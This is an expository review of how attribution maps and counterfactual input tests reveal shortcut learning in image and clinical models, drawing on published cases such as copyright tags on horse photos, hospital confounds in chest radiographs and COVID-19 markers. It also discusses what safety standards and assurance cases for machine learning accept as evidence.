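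### Why the baseline has to match the intervention

The third study, *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), helps explain why some correlations are so low. Dhawan used a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 classes of connection between cell types. He disabled each class in turn and measured the relative change in how strongly the model signalled motion along a fixed direction, across ten trained versions of the model and two behaviours.

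Disabling a connection can mean setting its signal to zero or replacing the signal with its average. If the signal is always 5 and each unit adds 1 to the output, setting it to zero lowers the output by 5, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. An attribution score of 5 for that connection therefore matches the effect of the first intervention but not the second.

Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each intervention from a gradient, was much more accurate when its scores were calculated for the same replacement used in the intervention. When Dhawan replaced signals with their averages from other films, scores calculated for that replacement had an average rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, compared with 0.126 for scores calculated for setting the signals to zero. Integrated Gradients also improved, from 0.12 to 0.57 for one behaviour and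 from 0.01 to 0.39 for the other.

The match mattered less for finding the most important connections. On average, the top 20 matched scores included about 13 of the 20 connections with the largest effects, while the top 20 mismatched scores included about 10. Mismatched attributions can therefore still help identify connections to examine, but their scores shouldn't be read as effect sizes.

The rank correlations in all three studies come from changing something inside a model, not an input feature such as a tag:

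| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | One sparse-autoencoder feature | GPT-2's preference between two words | 0.26 and 0.28 |
| Im and colleagues | A trained module's edit at one token | How well the module imitated a change of prompt | 0.58 and 0.68 |
| Dhawan | One class of connection | How strongly the fly model signalled motion along a fixed direction | 0.87 matched, 0.13 mismatched |

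The correlations can't be applied to radiographs, because they vary too much even among these studies and concern internal connections rather than patches of an image. The point about baselines still applies, because the arithmetic is the same. In the toy knee model, the attribution matched the effect of erasing the tag only when the baseline was the same film without the tag.

But someone who has made that film can run the network on it and measure the exact effect of erasing the tag. Attributions save work only when there are many candidates, since one calculation can score all 604 connections, while measuring them takes 604 interventions. A hospital with hundreds of table columns could use attributions to choose which ones to test first, but it couldn't assume that the rest don't matter. Even with matched scores, 18% of the connections with the 20 largest effects in Dhawan's experiment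 fell outside the attribution's top 40.

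## How hidden shortcuts were found in real models

Experimenters who plant a tag in the training data know what a good explanation should highlight. Researchers don't know this for an ordinary model, but they have still found shortcuts that no one planted, including one that closely resembles the hospital tag.

### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns across the image and passes the summary to a linear model. Their test results on horses gave no cause for suspicion, since the network had an average precision (a ranking score) of 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier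 80.5%.

The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back layer by layer to the pixels. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ and unit i contributed zᵢⱼ to it, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

For example, a unit with a relevance of 3 whose two inputs contributed 4 and 2 passes back 2 and 1.

On a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about 20% of the benchmark's horse photographs. When they erased the tag from a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

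The map suggested that the classifier was using the tag, and the edits confirmed it directly, so the finding doesn't depend on whether layer-wise relevance propagation is reliable in general. Erasing the tag showed that the classifier needed it to recognize the horse in that photograph, and adding it showed that it was enough to make the classifier label that car a horse. But a few edited photographs can't show how often the tag determines the label. Most of the horse photographs had no tag, and on many of those the classifier used the hurdles at horse shows.

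A counterfactual input test of the tag would have worked just as well, but researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tag. A tester with no suspicions could have covered each cell of an 8 by 8 grid in turn, using 65 queries per photograph, and would probably have found the corner containing the tag. This procedure is occlusion, an attribution method, so even a search by intervention would have started with an attribution map.

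Researchers deliberately planted the shortcut in the wolf and husky classifier, which people often mention alongside the horses. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), they chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to see whether people would notice that the resulting classifier was bad. Before seeing any explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned that it might be using snow. Trust dropped substantially after they saw the explanations, though the sample was small.

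### A shortcut that people missed in the maps

Nobody can study thousands of heat maps closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also used an automatic procedure that shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters similar ones, leaving people only a few clusters to inspect. For the horses, it produced four clusters: horse and rider, tag on an upright photograph, tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles.

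For aeroplanes, the clusters revealed a shortcut in the deep network, whose horse maps had looked reassuring. The network needed square inputs, so the developers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Around an aeroplane, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use as evidence for the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by changing the padding method, which strongly affected the output. They had missed the shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

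The choice of attribution method also affected what researchers could see in networks that learned to play Breakout. A good strategy in this video game is to dig a tunnel through the side of a wall and send the ball behind it. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the tunnel area more relevance as training went on. Gradient maps of the same networks never highlighted the tunnel, so someone using only gradient saliency would have seen no sign of the change in strategy.

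Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation to look for shortcuts in models trained without labels, and reported that such shortcuts were widespread. Developers build many other systems on these models, and those systems could inherit the shortcuts.

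### A pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart

In chest radiography, the first warning of a shortcut was a drop in performance. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

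The AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set was odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The likely explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set but only about a fifth of the other cases. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

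A performance drop can have other causes, such as different patients or different labelling, so Zech and colleagues ran two more experiments. They trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. They also built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, that differed in how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

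| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates differed, the networks did better at the hospitals they were trained on, but their advantage disappeared in Indiana. The improvement at the original hospitals is clear, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because the data there included only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide.

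These experiments changed the training data, not the input. They show that networks learn to exploit a difference between hospitals when there is one, but they don't measure how much a particular patient's score would change if someone altered the signs of the hospital in the input.

Zech and colleagues computed activation maps for the network that identified the hospital. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Many other regions also revealed the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. If the pneumonia network used the same clues, its output would barely change when one was erased, as with the "or" rule, so a test that erased one mark at a time would have given false reassurance. A map that highlighted most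 of the chest could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network was using the lungs.

Training a model for a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable radiograph came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only by looking through the images afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

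### A hip-fracture model and its scanner

Some of the same researchers then looked for this problem in 23,557 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*). Their models identified the scanner from the image alone with an AUC of 1.00, but detected fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. Hospital records alone, such as the scanner, department and order priority, predicted fractures better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89.

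A scanner's effect on an image can't be erased like a printed tag. Badgeley and colleagues therefore changed the test set. They paired the fracture images with images of unbroken hips from increasingly similar patients, on the reasoning that a model that sees the fracture itself should still be able to tell them apart:

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
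| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58) is no better than guessing, which is strong evidence that the model was hardly detecting fractures themselves. It is weaker evidence about the scanner in particular, because the last step matched all the hospital variables together. Matching also depends on having the right records. A team that had only age and sex would have seen the AUC fall from 0.77 to 0.76 and concluded that the model was fine.

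A saliency map would probably not have helped here. A scanner can affect the contrast or texture of every part of an image, including the hip joint, so a map that highlights the joint is consistent with a model that detects the fracture or one that identifies the scanner. A proper counterfactual test would compare images of the same hip, in the same position, from two scanners. Routine hospital data almost never contain such pairs.

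Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matched test on another team's hip-fracture model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They suggest several reasons. That model zoomed in on the joint and kept much more detail, and its training data came from emergency patients in Australia, among whom fractures had a weaker association with the hospital variables. The test was also less demanding because there were fewer variables to match on. Their own model was a quick one, built to compare many sets of variables, and it reduced each image to ten numbers before predicting anything. Its result therefore shows what can go wrong with hip-fracture software, but doesn't establish that this usually happens.

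### COVID-19 models and the height of the shoulders

The way developers had assembled the training data for the COVID-19 models was enough to raise suspicion. Several teams had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* rebuilt such a model using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original model when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

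To find out what the model was using, they computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the left and right markers, the image edges, and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a generative model to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably gave these edited images the opposite diagnosis, but because each edit changed many things at once, that result can't show which changes mattered.

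More specific edits could. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive image and a negative one, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size:

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
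| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of 13.85 in log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. The random patches are control edits. They also leave hard edges, so the model wasn't simply reacting to a pasted rectangle. Each row covers a single image, which is enough to prove that the model uses the marker but not to estimate a flip rate.

A well-read tester could have checked the markers without a saliency map, since Zech and colleagues had reported the metal tokens two years earlier. The shoulders are a better argument for attributions. They tended to touch the top of the frame in the positive images and sit slightly lower in the negative ones. Few people would have listed shoulder height as a feature to test, or the blue strips around the aeroplanes, which were not in the original photographs. In both cases, the maps highlighted a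 feature that a tester could then check. This is the best case for attribution methods, and it doesn't require their scores to be accurate. A map that highlights ten features, nine of them irrelevant, is still useful if a tester can check all ten with little effort.

An attribution map that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than one that does. The COVID-19 paper claims that methods such as Expected Gradients provably assign importance to the pixels that matter and none to those that don't. The first half of that claim is too strong, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that these methods can give a feature a score of zero even when the network responds to changes near the feature's actual value.

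Some later work looked for shortcuts in the data rather than in the models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review, conducted a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. The pipeline screens image collections before anyone trains a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These networks detect shortcuts that a model could exploit, so the finished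 model must still be tested to see whether it uses them.

### Changing a name in a prompt

Anyone who can send prompts to a language model can change one detail and compare the answers, even if the company offers the model only online. Im and colleagues began their 2026 study of ethical dilemmas by comparing answers to prompts with and without a user's opinion, but they needed access to the models' internals for the rest of their work.

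Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort referral letters into "urgent" and "routine", and an auditor wants to know whether the patient's name affects the result. She takes 500 letters and replaces each name with one that is more common in another ethnic group. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so she also runs the original letters twice without changing anything. With invented numbers:

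| Change in the answer | Name replaced | Same letter run again |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent to routine | 25 | 10 |
| Routine to urgent | 10 | 10 |
| None | 465 | 480 |

After the edit, 7% of the answers flip, but 4% flip without any edit, so the direction of the flips is more informative. Of the 35 letters that changed, 25 became less urgent, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. On net, 15 patients in 500, or 3%, lose their urgent status.

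One replacement name isn't enough, because a name can also suggest a person's age or social class. The auditor needs many names for each group and has to change pronouns and relatives' names to match. Even then, the result applies only to names, not to other clues to a patient's background, such as a mention of an interpreter.

She could run LIME or Kernel SHAP through the same service, but they would usually compare the name with a blank or a random replacement, and she wants to compare one name with another. She already knows which feature she is worried about, so an attribution would take more queries and answer her question less directly.

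### The searches that nobody published

Case reports can prove that a method sometimes works, but not how often. A team that finds nothing odd in its saliency maps rarely writes a paper about it, and neither does a team whose edits change no predictions. If 200 teams examined their models' maps, 40 of the models used a shortcut, and 10 of those 40 teams found it, readers would see ten papers in which the maps revealed the problem and wouldn't know about the other 30 models. Experiments with planted features don't have this gap, because the researchers count the misses as well as the hits.

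A few negative results have been published. The other team's hip-fracture model kept its AUC on matched patients, and three COVID-19 datasets showed no sharpness or contrast shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues also acknowledged that they had examined the aeroplane maps without noticing the padding. But all three results appeared in papers that also reported a shortcut, and the missed padding is known only because a second method later found it.

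## What standards and published safety arguments accept as evidence

Recent guidance on machine learning safety relies mainly on tests. Explanations appear less often, usually as supporting evidence. Some of the documents set requirements, others only give advice, and a few work through a safety argument for an example system.

### Stop signs in fog

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British Standards Institution, applies it to a network that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. The specification requires developers to provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A similar requirement for medical software would cover a knee network that reads the hospital tag, because reading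 the tag is an unintended property even if the network meets its accuracy target.

Every test case also needs pass/fail criteria. Testers have to combine established ways of choosing cases, including error guessing, which means using experience to predict what might go wrong. A saliency map could help them guess by highlighting a tag or a border, but Hawkins's example doesn't mention any explanation method.

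Its evidence consists of tests under varied conditions. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and the placement of the box around each sign. It must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and on damaged or partly hidden signs. People who did not develop the network assemble the test images, adding synthetic effects where they can't get real photographs. In the example, the network meets the target up to a haze level of 0.5.

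Adding haze to an image and observing the output is a counterfactual input test, although Hawkins calls it a robustness test and measures precision instead of a flip rate. The test supports the claim that the network tolerates haze. It provides much less evidence about unintended functionality, because a network that recognises stop signs partly from the road markings at junctions could pass every such test as long as signs and markings appear together. A tester could check for this by erasing the sign from photographs of junctions and counting how often the network still reports one. Hawkins says the example doesn't address every requirement in the specification.

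Covering every combination of conditions is also hard. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 sign classes in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the roughly 52,000 in the original collection. The data requirement covers only viable combinations, and synthetic images fill some of the gaps, but each additional yes/no feature that a tester wants to rule out, such as road markings, doubles the number of combinations.

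### Verification in AMLAS

Much of the stop-sign example follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, provide a reusable argument for each stage. The fifth stage, verification, has to establish that the finished network satisfies a stated safety requirement. Its argument has three parts:

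| Part of the argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Independence | The people who verify the network work separately from those who develop it |
| Tests | The network passes, the test data suit the operating context, and the test platform resembles the real one |
| Formal proof | The proof holds, and its mathematical model represents the network and its surroundings well enough |

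No part of this argument uses an explanation. Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability among the things developers consider when they design a network, but they don't use it to show that the network meets its safety requirement.

They ask for verification data that over-represents realistic cases likely to cause trouble, collected with an "adversarial mindset". This would make a large difference to the hospital. A rule that uses only the tag can score 95% on ordinary test films but 50% on a set where half the healthy knees and half the unhealthy knees are tagged. To build that set, a tester would have to suspect that the model was using the tag, and healthy tagged knees might be hard to find.

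The formal part of the argument can cover values between those a tester tried. DeepCert, the tool in the stop-sign example, can prove that no amount of fog below a given level will make the network misclassify any image in the verification set. A similar proof could cover every strength of the hospital tag from absent to fully printed. Ordinary queries can't do this without a known limit on how fast the output changes. The proof would apply only to the films it was run on and to the mathematical description of the tag. Paterson and colleagues warn that these techniques don't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

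AMLAS continues after deployment because a network can meet its requirements and still cause harm that nobody anticipated. One hazard of a decision-support system for prostate cancer emerged only during deployment. The system classified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue.

### What ISO/IEC means by an explanation

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have separate documents on functional safety and explainability. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a Technical Report, which gives information and advice but sets no binding requirements. India has adopted the same text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

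The ISO/IEC report lists transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk. Its chapter on verification and validation ends with a note on explainable AI that takes up about one of the report's 73 pages, after much longer material on data, metrics and testing. The introduction suggests why a transparent model would help. Developers can show that a model is compatible with the safety requirements if scientists understand how the inputs determine the right output. ISO/IEC consider compatibility hard to demonstrate without that understanding.

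In a comment on the report, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how anyone can verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical applications. ISO/IEC are developing a more detailed series, TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on methods, processes and architectures. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

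ISO/IEC published TS 6254, its specification on explainability, in 2025. The catalogue entry lists regulators and auditors among the specification's intended users (ISO/IEC, 2025). The public preview of the March 2025 draft, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC, 2025), distinguishes a *rationale* from a *justification*. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision. A justification gives information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, without assuming that the system used it. The draft counts an account of either one as an explanation, so an explanation under the draft need not identify the features the system used.

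Suppose the knee network gives a film grade 3 because of the tag, and the joint is also badly narrowed. "The joint is narrowed" is then a good justification for the grade but a false rationale. A radiologist who checks this explanation against the film will probably agree with it, since the joint is narrowed. An assessor who wants to know whether the network uses the tag needs a rationale, so she has to ask which kind of explanation the developer provided.

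The draft also uses the term *behavioural accuracy* for how well the outcomes suggested by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. High behavioural accuracy doesn't identify the rationale either. If every narrowed joint at the hospital comes with a tag and no healthy one does, the explanation "the network grades the joint" perfectly predicts the decisions of a network that reads only the tag. The prediction would fail on a film of a narrowed joint with the tag erased, so the check is much more useful if it includes counterfactual inputs.

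The ISO/IEC draft has an annex on concerns and limitations, with headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation and excessive persuasion. Its empirical methods include ablation, which removes something and observes the effect. ISO/IEC therefore treat some interventions as ways of explaining a system, so the "explainability evidence" promised in an assurance argument could be a heat map or a test.

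### A safety argument for taking patients off ventilators

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the clearest published examples of explanations in a safety argument. Its convolutional network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Clinicians who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back in an emergency, while removing it too late prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction of readiness is timely.

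The argument breaks this requirement into claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and verification and validation. The network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the simpler alternatives. Jia and colleagues chose the network for its performance and then used three explanation methods to support other parts of the argument:

| Explanation method | What it examined | Claim it supports |
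|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | The average score of each feature over the dataset | The predictions have a valid clinical association |
| Counterfactual examples | Three altered versions of one patient's record | The prediction is robust for that patient |
| Influence functions | The training patients with the most effect on one prediction | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement |

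They also state that the claims about data and software correctness have no supporting evidence yet, and that the robustness claim needs evidence from many more patients.

#### A ranking that matches clinical expectations

DeepLIFT, an attribution method, compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline input and divides the difference in output among the features. The highest-scoring features were the patient's sedation score, the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, the ventilator mode, and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with published weaning criteria, consulted clinicians, and concluded that the ranking supported the claim of valid clinical association.

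The ranking gives clinicians something specific to challenge. If the patient's record number had come first, they would have known something was wrong. But a good match with clinical expectations shows only that the ranking is plausible, not that the network works that way, because a program that ignored the network and printed the clinicians' own checklist would match even better.

The near-zero scores are weaker evidence than the high ones. The baseline was a record with every feature set to its lowest value in the dataset. If the network receives gender as 0 or 1, every patient coded 0 matches the baseline on gender, so gender scores zero for that patient even if changing the code to 1 would change the prediction. If the average used signed scores, positive and negative scores could also cancel.

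A counterfactual input test could show whether the network's predictions depend on the gender column. The tester would change the gender entry in each patient's record, run the network again, and count the changed predictions. This would take one extra query per patient. The result would apply only to the column, not to other signs of gender in the record.

Jia and colleagues consider the ventilator mode relevant because some modes can't easily support weaning. But clinicians set the mode, and they may change it after deciding that a patient is nearly ready for weaning. The network could then be predicting readiness partly from a decision they have already made, much as the hip-fracture model could use hospital records of how staff had handled the patient. The mode ranks near the top of the attribution, but someone has to investigate how clinicians use it before calling it a proper feature.

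#### One patient and five changes

The counterfactual examples came from DiCE, a program that works in the opposite direction from a counterfactual input test. It starts with the output the user wants and searches for input changes, usually to several features at once, that produce it.

The patient was a 78-year-old woman, and the network gave a value of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. DiCE found three altered records that brought the value below 0.5:

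| Altered record | Features changed | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features have to change to flip the prediction, which they interpret as robustness for this patient. The search shows that five changes are enough, but there might be a smaller set that DiCE didn't find. Testing every subset of the five changes in the first altered record would take 30 more queries, because there are 32 subsets and the outputs for none and all of the changes are already known. Those queries still wouldn't test changes to other features or to other values.

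All three records also change the result of the patient's spontaneous breathing trial to "successfully completed", change the ventilator mode, and lower one of the pressure settings from 10 to 5. One of these changes might account for most of the effect on the prediction, which would matter because the validation objective is to avoid over-reliance on a specific input feature. The tester could change the breathing trial result alone and see whether the prediction flips.

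A flipped prediction wouldn't necessarily be bad, since a successful breathing trial is a good reason to consider removing the tube. A network that needed five changes before it responded to a successful trial might be too slow to recognise that a patient was ready. The number of changes needed to flip a prediction can measure a network's stability, but clinicians have to say how much stability is appropriate.

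#### Which training patients to leave out

The third method examined the training data instead of the input features. Some patients in the dataset had needed their breathing tube back within 48 hours, and Jia and colleagues suspected that including them would teach the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one network with these patients and another without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly recommended continued ventilation.

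Influence functions estimate how much the error on a test patient would change if one training patient counted slightly more. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients for this prediction had failed extubations. Among the most influential patients with failed extubations, more worsened the prediction than improved it, so the researchers excluded all patients with failed extubations.

The choice may well have been right, but one test patient is little evidence for it, especially since that patient's prediction got worse when the group was included. Comparing all the patients on whom the two networks disagreed would have supported the choice more directly. The explanation was most useful here for suggesting which part of the data to examine.

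#### Useful but insufficient

Jia and colleagues say explicitly that their evidence from explanations isn't enough alone to justify using the network on patients. Such use would often also require clinical trials and regulatory approval, as well as conventional software checks such as static analysis and test coverage.

Researchers don't agree on how to evaluate explanation methods. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM both passed the 2018 randomisation tests, but a later comparison rated Grad-CAM highly and not gradient maps. Explanations would still be limited if evaluation improved. An explanation that matched a complicated model exactly could replace the model, so any simpler one must leave something out. An explanation also describes what the model does without showing whether the model should do it. Jia and colleagues assign that judgement to clinicians.

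### An argument for interpretability

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020), also from York, sets out how to argue that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer has to show that the method is right, that explanations reach the right people at the right time and place, and that those people can understand the format.

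The argument must show that the method provides the required type of explanation and is "suitably faithful" to the model's process. Ward and Habli require faithfulness because users may find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong. They cite evidence that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well and still mislead. It may not capture causal relationships, several different explanations may fit equally well, and a small change in the input may change the explanation considerably.

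Ward and Habli's example is a system from DeepMind that diagnoses retinal disease. One network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and a second network makes the diagnosis from that map. Clinicians can inspect the map, and the order of the steps resembles their own. Ward and Habli call this faithful because the structure they describe is the system's actual structure, even though the two networks remain opaque.

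This kind of evidence is stronger than a heat map in one respect. If the second network receives only the tissue map, a printed tag on the scan can affect the diagnosis only by changing the map. A tester could add a tag to a scan and compare the maps produced with and without it. If the maps were identical, the tag could not have affected the diagnosis for that scan. If they differed, the tester would still have to check whether the difference changed the diagnosis.

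A completed interpretability argument would show that particular people can understand the system well enough for a particular purpose, such as investigating an accident. It wouldn't show that the system is safe. The hospital might need such an argument, but it would need separate evidence that its tag has no effect.

### Should explanations count as evidence at all?

Jia and colleagues would accept explanations as part of a larger argument. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is more sceptical and recommends thorough validation instead. Jia and colleagues agree with Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations are descriptive, but see them as a link between the model and clinical judgement.

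Past cases of medical shortcuts partly support both sides. Testing at outside hospitals revealed the pneumonia model's weakness but not its cause, while saliency maps helped researchers find the raised shoulders in the COVID-19 images. A hospital that ignored all explanations would lose an easy way to spot possible shortcuts, though it would still need a test to confirm them.

More narrowly, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly when someone can state a specific question about its behaviour, because complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing on some such questions. Direct querying suits the hospital tag well but helps less at the start of an investigation, when nobody has named a feature to test.

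Jia and colleagues also cite Rudin's view that developers should use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. With logistic regression, an assessor could read the coefficient for gender and know exactly how changing that column would affect every patient's log odds. In this case, using logistic regression would have lowered the AUC from 0.923 to 0.827. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many patients would receive a worse recommendation and how much harm a hidden shortcut could do, and the AUC measures neither.

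### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor who receives only a heat map and a caption can't judge what it shows, because the scores depend on choices such as the baseline. For an attribution, the record should therefore contain at least the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Method | The exact variant and software version, the output it explains, and whether viewers see signed or absolute scores |
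| Baseline | The reference input or dataset, the reason for choosing it, and the scores from another reasonable baseline |
| Sanity check | Scores from this network before and after randomising every weight, in the form viewers will see, with the change in the network's outputs |
| Known-feature check | Scores from one network that relies on the feature and another that ignores it |
| Inputs | The number of inputs, the rule for choosing them, and every case that the reviewers examined |

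The ventilator argument covers part of this list. Jia and colleagues name the method and the baseline, and justify the method by how it handles saturation and abrupt changes in the gradient. An assessor would also want to know whether randomizing the network's weights changes the ranking, and whether gender still scores near zero when the baseline is a typical patient. Developers can produce misleading attributions, so the assessor should be able to recompute the scores independently.

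A flip rate also means little without a description of the test:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Edit procedure | The exact change, the editing software and its settings, a sample of the pairs, and the share of pairs with unintended changes |
| Control edits | Results from edits of the same kind that leave the feature alone, and from repeat runs if the model's output varies |
| Coverage | The population, the values and combinations tried, and the plausible features that nobody tested |
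| Results | Flips in each direction, changes in the underlying score, the largest change, and a confidence interval |
| Pass criterion | The limit on harmful changes, which the tester sets before running the model |

For the hospital, "we removed the tag and nothing changed" would be expanded to include the tag's letters and position, the hospitals and grades of arthritis in the sample, and how many predictions flipped when a blank box was put in the same place. It would also include the fact that the tester hadn't varied the scanner's border, so the assessor could decide whether the border was serious enough to need its own test.

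The requirement for pass/fail criteria in ISO/PAS 8800 also affects the size of the test. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the tag changes fewer than 3 grades in 1,000. About 1,000 randomly chosen pairs are enough if none of them flips. Allowing one flip requires about 1,600 pairs, and allowing two requires about 2,100. The hospital has to choose one of these plans in advance, because a tester who adds more pairs after each flip until the result looks acceptable has a higher chance of passing a network that should fail.

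Counterfactual test results and attribution maps apply only to the version of the network that produced them. Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations when they update a model. Counterfactual tests should be rerun for the same reason. The tests are usually easier to repeat, because the hospital can run its saved pairs of films through the new version in an afternoon, while someone has to interpret each new set of attribution maps.
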